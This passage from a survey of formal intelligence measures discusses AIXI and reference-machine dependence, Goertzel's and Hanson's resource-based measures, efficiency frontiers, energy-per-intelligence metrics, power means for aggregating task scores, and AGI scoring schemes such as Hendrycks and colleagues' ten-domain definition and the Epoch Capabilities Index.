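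AIXI also starts with no particular knowledge of Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, but adds that Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence. The report cautions that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a method for training language models. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

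### The choice of reference machine

The main objection to universal intelligence is that complexity, K, depends on the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. That change is relatively small for very long programs, but it can still greatly affect the weights, because a 20-bit change in K multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

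The button example shows that the choice of machine can change the scores. A new machine could run chess when given the one-bit program "1", and treat any program starting with "0" as the old machine would have treated the rest of it. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and the weights of the button games fall to 1/16 and 1/32. The specialist scores 0.51 and the generalist 0.05, though neither agent has changed. Hibbard proved that for any environment, a suitable machine gives that environment a weight of 1/2 and makes the combined weight of all the others as small as one likes.

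Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even AIXI is vulnerable to the choice of reference machine. AIXI needs its own reference machine to set its prior, the probabilities it assigns to environments before it has seen anything. It is guaranteed the top score only if that machine matches the one used for the measure. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to a world where any departure from a fixed rule leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the rule, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so AIXI never finds evidence against it. AIXI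 therefore breaks the rule only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

A rule that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and gets the others wrong earns a third of the available reward. Guessing at random would earn half, but AIXI would stick to this rule under a suitable dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI with a bad prior can score almost as low as any agent can. Conversely, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine.

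These results also weaken an older argument for AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any behaviour there is a computable environment that rewards it and punishes the alternative.

### No free lunch

"No free lunch" theorems show why a measure of intelligence should not give every environment equal weight, even though doing so might seem fairer. Hibbard proved one for a finite version of universal intelligence. His environments are machines with a limited number of internal states, none of which ever recurs, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a highly intelligent agent and one that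 acts at random both score 0.5.

The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with another that is identical except that it gives a reward of 0. Because states never recur, the agent cannot find out which of the two it is in before it acts. Past experience is therefore useless on average, so an agent that learns has no advantage over one that does not.

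Legg and Hutter had already replied to a critic who cited an earlier theorem of this kind that such theorems assume equal weights, which universal intelligence does not use. They are correct, but this means that the measure distinguishes between agents only because of its weights, so the choice of weights needs a good defence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting the environments.

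### Attempts at a better reference machine

Researchers have looked for a natural reference machine without success. Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of probabilities over machines from how easily each machine can imitate the others, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone must still choose the standard. This rule would also admit some bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine whose dogma holds until expected reward drops to 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction must describe the dogma, which takes little space if the dogma is "do nothing".

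Another fix is to make AIXI explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one plausible environment at random and acts for a while as if it were real. Exploration can help an agent overcome a bad prior, but it may also lead to wasteful or dangerous experiments. It doesn't fix the intelligence measure, whose weights don't depend on the agent's behavior.

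Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating the score. Numerical variables make the environments more like the physical world, where similar actions tend to have similar results.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is a prompt in plain English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which generates Italy, Slovenia, Croatia and so on. The prompt's length in bits depends on how improbable its wording is under the model, given the start of the sequence. Hernández-Orallo adds to this length the base-two logarithm of the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model processes to produce the answer. The sum is a version of Levin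 complexity, which counts running time as well as program length. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity is computable in principle, because a searcher who has found one working program can rule out any program that runs for too long.

Hernández-Orallo asked twelve models for the next five terms of 51 sequences. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, success rates were lower on harder sequences (a correlation of −0.79). Ten of the models also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and their ability on the sequences had a correlation of 0.76 with that score. The most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate of one-third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits.

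The choice of reference machine still affected the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated success rate fell to one-third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4-reasoning, the figures were 97 and 125, which put Gemini ahead. Part of the change may be due to chance, since the sets of sequences were small and not identical. A language model is a sensible reference machine for tasks that interest people, although Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. The test also leaves out interaction. Legg and Hutter criticised its 1998 predecessor, the C-test, for the same omission, because an agent in the real world has to act as well as predict.

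### Goertzel's two measures

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts that the weights are a choice. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) introduced two measures for people and practical AI systems, which are general in some ways and specialised in others. The first, pragmatic general intelligence, replaces the universal weights with whatever probabilities suit the purpose:

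Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and periods T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g within it. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging that goal and 0 if not. This rules out judging a chess player after two seconds, for example. V is the agent's expected success at the goal over that period. Someone who wants a household robot can give high weights to kitchens and zero weight to random button games.

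This makes the measure more useful, but a score then has no meaning without the list of weights. Genewein and colleagues allow a similar change to universal intelligence, restricting it to tasks of "current and future human interest". They note that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the guarantees proved for AIXI.

Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, also accounts for the resources consumed. Q is the amount of computing resources, with time, memory and energy combined into one number, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. Each term in the sum is multiplied by η(Q)/Q, and the sum also covers all values of Q. If an agent always uses the same amount, this divides its success by Q.

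The efficiency score is an input-output measure. It is the average success at weighted goals (the output) per unit of computing resources (the input). In the example with equal weights, the specialist scored 0.40 and the generalist 0.37. If the specialist uses ten units of computing and the generalist one, their efficiency scores are 0.04 and 0.37.

Dividing by resource use can also give a high score to an incompetent agent that uses very few resources. An agent that presses buttons at random and loses at chess has an average success of 0.07. If it uses a hundredth of a unit of resources, it scores 6.7, far more than either of the other two agents. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside success. This avoids the absurd result but no longer produces a single score.

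Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's efficient success is spread over weighted contexts. Success spread equally over eight contexts gives 3 bits of breadth, and success in only one gives 0. An agent that is equally bad at everything also scores high, so breadth is useful only alongside a measure of success.

### How these measures differ from optimisation power

Yudkowsky wanted observers to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. Legg and Hutter, and Goertzel, instead supply the goal in their measures, either through the reward or as an explicit instruction. The tester then doesn't have to guess what an agent wants, but an agent with other aims gets no credit for achieving them. For example, Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same reasoning to minimise reward. It has the lowest universal intelligence of any agent, but an observer who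 inferred its goal would credit it with enormous optimisation power.

Optimisation power doesn't require breadth, since a single brilliant chess move can show a great deal of optimisation power. Yudkowsky added the requirement of many domains only when he defined intelligence. Universal intelligence covers many environments by definition, but someone can choose a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to one of them. Goertzel's measures are as broad as the chosen weights, so they can describe a general assistant or a chess computer.

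## Intelligence as a production function

Goertzel's efficiency measure divides success by resources, as Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence does. Hanson thought the division made little sense. He proposed a production function instead, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features:

output on task j = Fⱼ(inputs, features)

Features, unlike inputs, are properties of the system itself, such as its algorithm or how it organises its memory. Each task has its own production function, since a system can be good at chess and bad at translation. Hanson thought the informative quantities were the partial derivatives, the rates at which output rises when one input or feature changes and the rest stay the same.

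Hanson took research on human IQ as his model. Psychologists treat IQ as a feature of a brain and study how people's output on each task varies with it, both when other inputs are in a normal range and when they vary widely. He called even this "pretty hard". For machines, someone would also have to decide which tasks to group together, which inputs to combine into one quantity, and which of the inputs or features count as intelligence.

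### Four terms from economics

The terms are easiest to follow with a system whose output depends only on compute, C:

output = A × √C

Output could be the number of problems solved in a day, and A is how good the system is at turning compute into solutions.

- Marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input, with the others held fixed. If A is 10 and the system already has 100 units of compute, the next unit adds about 0.5.
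- Returns to scale describe what happens when every input grows by the same factor. Here, four times the compute gives only twice the output, so returns are decreasing. With constant returns, output would also grow fourfold.
- Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain. In this formula it is A. A system with an A of 10 produces 25% more than one with an A of 8 from the same compute.
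- Elasticity of substitution is how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a value of 0.61 for compute and human researchers in AI research. At that value, if researchers' pay rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory looking for the cheapest mix would use about 6% more compute per researcher.

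### Why dividing by resources fails

Suppose system P has an A of 10 and runs on 100 units of compute, while system Q has an A of 8 and runs on 25. P produces 100, or 1 per unit of compute, and Q produces 40, or 1.6 per unit, so the ratio ranks Q higher. But P produces more than Q whenever both have the same amount of compute. With 25 units each, P produces 50 and Q produces 40. With 100 units each, P produces 100 and Q produces 80.

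The ratio of output to compute is misleading because returns to compute are decreasing. In this example the ratio is A/√C, which falls as compute rises. P is the same system throughout, but its ratio is 1 with 100 units of compute, 2 with 25 and 10 with one. One reader made the same point about money: giving someone so much that they barely benefit from more does not make them stupider. Another replied that the denominator should be the resources a task needs, not the resources an agent owns. That fixes the money example but not P's case, because P needs all 100 units to produce 100.

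Dividing output by input works when returns are constant. If output were A × C, the ratio would equal A at every budget C. Anyone who divides is therefore assuming constant returns, usually without checking.

Yudkowsky agreed that his division was "very naive" and gave his own example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation power with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected that the 80-bit mind was better designed. A comparison with random search supports him. If each operation could test one random outcome, a trillion operations would find an outcome worth about 40 bits, and two trillion would add only one bit. By that standard, the 40-bit mind does no better than random search, while the 80-bit mind does 39 bits better.

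The two results still don't show how well either mind would do with the other's resources. A commenter on the post suggested that the ability to make use of more resources, or to manage with fewer, might be one dimension of intelligence.

Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson's derivatives were any less naive, since a derivative divides extra output by extra resources. A single derivative is no less naive, because at their actual budgets P's marginal product is 0.5 and Q's is 0.8, which wrongly puts Q ahead again. Hanson's proposal avoids this error only if someone compares the systems at the same inputs.

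Yudkowsky conceded that ranking human engineers above natural selection only requires comparing their performance with the same resources, which gives an order but not a quantity. He wrote that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked against each other.

### Frontiers and crossing curves

One system dominates another if it does at least as well at every budget and better at some. P dominates Q. Another system, R, produces one unit of output per unit of compute.

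| Compute | Output of P | Output of Q | Output of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 160 | 400 |

P does better than R below 100 units and worse above, so neither dominates the other. Ranking them requires choosing a budget or deciding how much each budget matters. The ordering is partial because P ranks above Q, but R has no fixed place relative to either.

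The efficiency frontier is the best output that any available system can produce at each budget. Here it follows P up to 100 units and R above that. Lost output and wasted input both measure a system's distance from the frontier. With 100 units, Q produces an output of 80, which is 80% of the frontier output. P could produce the same output with 64 units, so Q wastes 36% of its compute.

Data envelopment analysis applies this idea to many producers at once. It builds a frontier from the best performers in the data and gives each producer a score between 0 and 1. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2022) uses this method to compare language models. A model counts as more efficient than another if it reaches the same accuracy with less training data. The paper warns that the method accepts almost any data, so the results are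 meaningful only if the analyst chooses the inputs and outputs carefully.

A larger analysis shows what can go wrong. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) assumed constant returns and scored the efficiency of 318 models, with price as the only input and a quality rating from 0 to 100 as the only output. Only two models were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at one cent per million tokens. The average efficiency score was 0.087, and Anthropic's models averaged 0.04.

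With one input, one output and constant returns, these scores are quality per dollar relative to the best in the data. A model that costs $10 per million tokens would need a quality rating a thousand times as high as a one-cent model's to get the same score, which is nearly impossible on a 100-point scale. The same mistake put Q ahead of P. Du also ran a version that allows returns to vary. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the first, so many models must have changed rank.

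Another method, stochastic frontier analysis, recognises that a producer can fall short of the frontier through bad luck as well as inefficiency. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) takes from it the idea that a language model's output is partly random, but uses a simpler measure, the cost of one attempt at a problem divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 8 cents on average. Dividing works because the attempts are independent and cost the same, so returns are constant. The user must be able to recognise a correct answer.

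They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with a human expert as the alternative whenever that was cheaper. For two-digit addition, the average cost per problem was about $0.00005 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and $0.019 with OpenAI's o1, nearly 400 times as much. For problems from a mathematics competition, it was $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1. The ranking of models can therefore change with the task as well as the budget, and a single ranking of these models by cost would be wrong for one of the two tasks.

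*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes giving each system a single score, its straight-line distance from the frontier on a graph of cost against performance. That distance depends on the scale of each axis, so changing the units of cost can change which of two systems is closer to the frontier. The paper's alternative, comparing each system with the frontier at the same cost, avoids this problem.

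### Which feature is the intelligence?

Total factor productivity is an obvious candidate for Hanson's missing feature, because it is what distinguishes P from Q. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated total factor productivity for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fitted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to the model's training compute, release date and developer. The resulting scaling law is a production function fitted to data.

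Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones), enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Over the period, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. After accounting for these factors, productivity still varied even among models from the same developer, with those at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

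Productivity is a reasonable measure of how well engineers built a model, but not of what the model can do. A small model with a modest score could be more productive than the model with the highest score. GPT-4.5 had the top score at the end of the period Mertens and colleagues studied, and they attribute 88% of its performance to the amount of compute it used. Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first year of their data. It used compute more efficiently relative to Meta's other models than GPT-4.5 did relative to OpenAI's.

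Because productivity is a residual, it also includes everything that nobody measured. For language models this includes better data, fine-tuning and training on the outputs of other models. Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in the cost of tokens to the residual and −0.9% to hardware, and concludes that better software caused the fall. But Du's data are prices, and Du also finds that competition made them fall faster from May 2024, so part of the residual probably comes from lower profit margins.

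Another weakness of a single multiplier is that it implies enough copies of a weak system can always match a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that an AI can do at all) from efficiency (its output per unit of compute on those tasks), so that neither can make up for a lack of the other.

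The marginal product of compute is another candidate. In the economic model of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), each agent has a technology parameter, and agents with a higher value gain more from each extra unit of resources. At equal budgets, marginal product correctly ranks P above Q. But at 49 units of compute it wrongly ranks R above P. P produces 70 and R only 49, yet another unit would add just 0.7 to P's output, while R always gains 1. Marginal product is the right quantity for deciding which system should get the next chip, but it does not show which system is more able now.

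Hanson's comparison with IQ suggests varying the model itself. A tester could replace one language model with another, keep the harness, compute and time the same, and record the change in output. This is a good way to measure how much a better model helps in a particular job. But to turn the result into a rate, the tester needs a scale for how much better the new model is. IQ provides such a scale for people, but the exercise was meant to produce one for machines.

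The remaining option is the whole curve, meaning output at every level of input, which avoids all these errors and shows where one system overtakes another. It requires a lot of testing, because every system has to be run at many input levels on many tasks. The tester also has to specify whether the curve describes a model or a training method. A finished language model can use more compute to answer a question, so a curve for answering compute describes that model. Using more training compute produces a different model, so a curve for training compute describes the training method.

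The curve is the best of these answers, though it makes the word "intelligence" almost unnecessary. Hanson might have accepted that, since he thought intelligence was not among the best of the many useful concepts people had for describing software.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Production functions suit factories because steel and trucks come in interchangeable units. Yudkowsky pointed out that information mostly does not. Two copies of a file, for example, are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce an essay, nobody can say how many units of information went in or came out.

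This is a bigger problem for outputs than for inputs, since the work on even a unique essay can be measured in hours. A tester can count outputs that meet a common standard, such as repaired programs, but then easy and hard repairs count equally. Another option is Yudkowsky's unit, bits of optimisation power. Hanson was willing to suppose that output came in these bits, and objected mainly to dividing output by input. A graph of bits against compute would combine their proposals.

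Economists usually add up different kinds of goods using their market prices. Yudkowsky replied that this just leaves the problem to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Prices also can't be used to measure how intelligent an entire economy is, because a more intelligent economy might set different prices. Hanson answered that markets at least help to group and measure inputs, which would be even harder without them.

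AI prices give Yudkowsky's view some support. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. Du attributes the gap to market power, not to the cost of reasoning. An analyst who measured input by price would have concluded that o1 needed 27 times as much input per token as R1.

Erol and colleagues use the economist M. J. Farrell's distinction between technical and price efficiency. A producer is technically efficient if it could not reduce any input without losing output. It is price efficient if it uses the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. Judging technical efficiency requires only physical quantities, such as operations and hours, so it does not depend on anyone's valuations, but many systems can't be ranked this way. If one system solves a problem with less compute and another solves it in less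 time, we need a price, or some other exchange rate between compute and time, to decide which did better.

Another objection is that an intelligent system may skip the tasks that economists measure. If they measure lighting output in candles, the inventor of the light bulb appears to produce nothing. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI or an economy that replaced money with something else, which would leave economists no prices to work with.

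The best reply is to measure something closer to the final goal, such as hours of light. A production function does not specify the route from inputs to output, so any shortcut to that goal counts. But final goals often take longer to measure, and a resourceful agent may find inputs that nobody listed, such as help from people it persuades.

### Balancing resources inside a mind

Yudkowsky's remaining objection concerns the resources within a system, which have no market prices. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improving systems will come to allocate their resources by a universal principle. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls it the resource balance principle. An extra unit of a resource should add the same expected utility in every subsystem, because otherwise the system could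 do better by moving resources to where they would add more.

Suppose a chess program divides 164 units of compute between planning attacks and checking for threats. Planning with *a* units adds 10√*a* to expected utility, and checking with *b* units adds 8√*b*. An equal split gives a total of about 163.0. Another unit would then add 0.55 if used for planning but only 0.44 if used for checking, so the program should shift compute to planning. The best split is 100 for planning and 64 for checking, which gives a total of 164, and another unit would then add 0.5 in either place. Omohundro applies the same rule to memories, sense organs and the effort a system spends on mathematical theorems.

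As Yudkowsky noted, the principle makes expected utility a kind of currency inside an AI. An engineer who can assume that a system is balanced can use this currency to compare its algorithms. The currency is much less useful to an outside observer. If a mind would trade two units of processing power for one of memory, the observer can't tell from the trade alone whether memory is really twice as valuable or the mind is bad at using its processors.

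With software, an experimenter can often get around this by changing one resource at a time, such as memory or processing power, and measuring how much each adds to the program's output. The experimenter does not need to know how the program works inside or assume that it is well balanced. This is Hanson's method, and it works best for systems that people can copy and rerun, which they cannot do with a national economy.

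### What intelligence adds to economics

Hanson in turn questioned whether a general concept of intelligence was useful in economics. Yudkowsky answered in a follow-up post on 30 October 2008 that economists study interactions that repeat. For example, a manufacturer can repeatedly use three units of steel and one of labour to make a truck that carries five units of grain a week. But someone first had to design the truck, and a cleverer design might need less steel or less labour.

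In Hanson's terms, a better design changes the production function itself. Yudkowsky accepted that designing a car and running a hedge fund take different skills, learned in different schools and traditions. He argued that these skills still have a common origin in human brains, which share most of their genes and learn in similar ways, and without which there would be no designs or economy.

This is a good argument that intelligence raises productivity. It doesn't give a way to measure intelligence, because many other things also raise productivity and the argument doesn't separate their effects. One commenter asked what the idea predicts about economies that standard economics does not, and the post has no clear answer.

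*Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) argues that the economists' terms "labor" and "capital" carry hidden assumptions that artificial general intelligence would break. An AI system consists of chips and programs, which economists would call capital, but it could do the work of labor. This is a reason to distrust elasticities estimated from the past, when machines and workers were easier to tell apart, but it does not affect the definition of a production function, which allows any list of inputs.

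### Energy as the denominator

If inputs are hard to combine, one solution is to choose an input that every physical system uses. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes energy, partly because the human brain uses far less power than AI systems of comparable ability. The measure is:

Φ = P / I

P is power in watts, and I is a weighted sum of scores on a fixed set of tasks, a finite version of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. A lower Φ is better. Φ describes a program and its hardware together, because the same program can give the same answers on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip but have a different Φ on each.

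Perrier derives a lower limit for Φ from physics:

1. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, c. At room temperature, c is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. A system that performs N irreversible bit operations uses F × N × c joules, where F is the overhead of real hardware compared with this minimum.
3. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most α × N, where α is the useful intelligence obtained per operation.
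4. Dividing the energy by the running time, τ, gives the power. Dividing again by the greatest possible intelligence gives Φ ≥ cF / (ατ).

The physics in the first step is solid, but the limit depends on the assumption that connects intelligence to erased bits. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely this assumption holds. The number α is also a productivity residual. A better algorithm has a higher α, and the derivation gives no upper bound on α.

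Another problem is that dividing by watts can favor a slower machine, because a watt is a joule per second. Suppose two machines each use 1,000 joules to earn the same score, one in 10 seconds and the other in 100. The fast machine draws 100 watts and the slow one draws 10, so the slow machine's Φ is ten times better, even though it used the same energy and took longer.

The choice between watts and joules can determine whether models or hardware contributed more to a gain in efficiency. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) inverted the ratio, dividing accuracy by power, for language models small enough to run on local machines. Between the best combination of model and hardware from 2023 and the best from 2025, success on chat and reasoning questions rose from 23% to 71%, and accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better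 models and 1.7 to better hardware. Because newer hardware is also faster, accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 18, and hardware's contribution rose to a factor of 5.9.

Accuracy per joule also depends on the load on the machine. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues had cloud hardware process 64 questions together instead of one at a time, accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. These figures are useful for planning a data centre or a phone, but they would be strange measures of intelligence, since a model does not become more intelligent when more people use it.

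Measuring only what a system uses while running also leaves out the energy used to train it. *Artificial Agency Program* argues that this energy should be counted for large models. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, counts training and running energy separately and asks when training saves as much energy as it used. In the paper's model of search, each bit of information a system has about a class of tasks can at most roughly double its speed on them, so 10 bits could make it about a thousand times as fast. The speedup must persist as the number of tasks grows, which rules out a system that has only memorised answers. Acquiring the information takes energy, which the system recovers only if it does enough work afterwards.

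If training uses a gigawatt-hour and the trained model then saves a tenth of a watt-hour on each question, the model must answer ten billion questions to offset the energy used in training. Two identical models can therefore have very different lifetime efficiency if one attracts more users.

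## Combining scores on many tasks into one measure of generality

Even when systems are compared at equal inputs, each has a separate score on every task, and combining those scores into one number requires a rule for how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Suppose two systems take three tests, each marked from 0 to 1. The first scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and the second scores 0.6 on all three. Both average 0.6, but most employers would prefer one to the other. The second is better for a job that needs all three skills every day, while the first is better if a colleague can take over the third task.

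### Power means

The geometric mean is a stricter rule than the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. It multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Both belong to a family called power means:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much a strong score can make up for a weak one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The table also includes a variant of the uneven system that scores 0.1 on the third test.

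| Rule | p | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Values of p above 1 favour specialists. At p = 2, the uneven system scores 0.73 and the even one still scores 0.6.

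Economists use the same formula, with inputs in place of scores, to model production when the inputs are imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p), which is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the lowest score. Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between compute and human researchers corresponds to a p of about −0.64. Economists can estimate p by observing how output changes when the mix of inputs changes. Test scores usually have no corresponding output to measure, so the analyst has to choose p.

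With a low p, the combined score also depends on what counts as zero. A system that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% of them right. If the tester records the uneven system's failed test as 0.25 instead of 0, its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.59, almost the same as the even system's.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores an AI system by the arithmetic mean of its results in ten domains of human mental ability, so each domain is worth 10%. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. A system that gets full marks in all ten domains counts as AGI.

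| Domain | Examples | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a short list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story after a delay | 0% | 0% |
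| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories.

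Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, without estimating how much each ability contributes to anything else. They also left out physical skills and the specialised knowledge that employers pay for, and they do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. Because each domain has a cap, a model that proved new theorems would get the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5. The cap suits a comparison with an educated adult, but the score cannot reflect superhuman ability.

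They test narrow abilities separately because a system can sometimes pass a broader task by working around an ability it lacks. For example, an assistant whose harness saves notes to a file may appear to remember last week's conversation. Whether the notes should count depends on whether the tester is measuring the model alone or with its harness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a related ambiguity in the definition, which does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

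### Stricter means on the same data

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that an arithmetic mean lets skill at mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati rescored the ten domains with values of p from 1 down to −1, then averaged the results over that range to get a "coherence" score. The calculation starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than in the table above.

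| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing that zero with a tiny positive number. A replacement ten times smaller would have given about 13%, so the 16% has no clear meaning.

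Averaging over the range makes this problem smaller, but a single zero still lowers the score a lot. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score less than 40%, while its arithmetic mean would be 90%. A person with severe amnesia, who cannot form new memories but is otherwise unimpaired, has roughly this profile. They might do well at crosswords but be unable to learn a new job. It would be hard to choose between 90% and 40% without knowing what the person needed to do.

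Fourati's main argument is that abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and lasting learning needs long-term memory. This is a good reason to choose a p below 1, but not a reason to choose any particular value. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles solved and an average of human abilities are different quantities, and easier puzzles would have matched a mean with a higher p.

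How a tester groups tasks matters more when the mean penalizes low scores heavily. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning under a weighted arithmetic mean of that ability's five parts, but only 19% under a weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero on one part, working out unstated rules from feedback. Dividing abilities more finely tends to reveal more zeros.

The choice of p doesn't change the threshold for AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues set. Because every domain has a cap, a system can reach 100% on any power mean only by getting full marks in all ten. But the choice does affect how partial progress looks, and therefore which improvement seems most urgent. Raising GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 30% of full marks would add three points to its arithmetic mean and lift its geometric mean from zero to about 54%. The same gain in vision would also add three points to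 the arithmetic mean, but would leave the geometric mean at zero.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most AI models have taken only some of the available benchmarks, so averaging their scores would be like comparing students who sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the exams along with the ability of the students. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

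The index assumes that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope, α, is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

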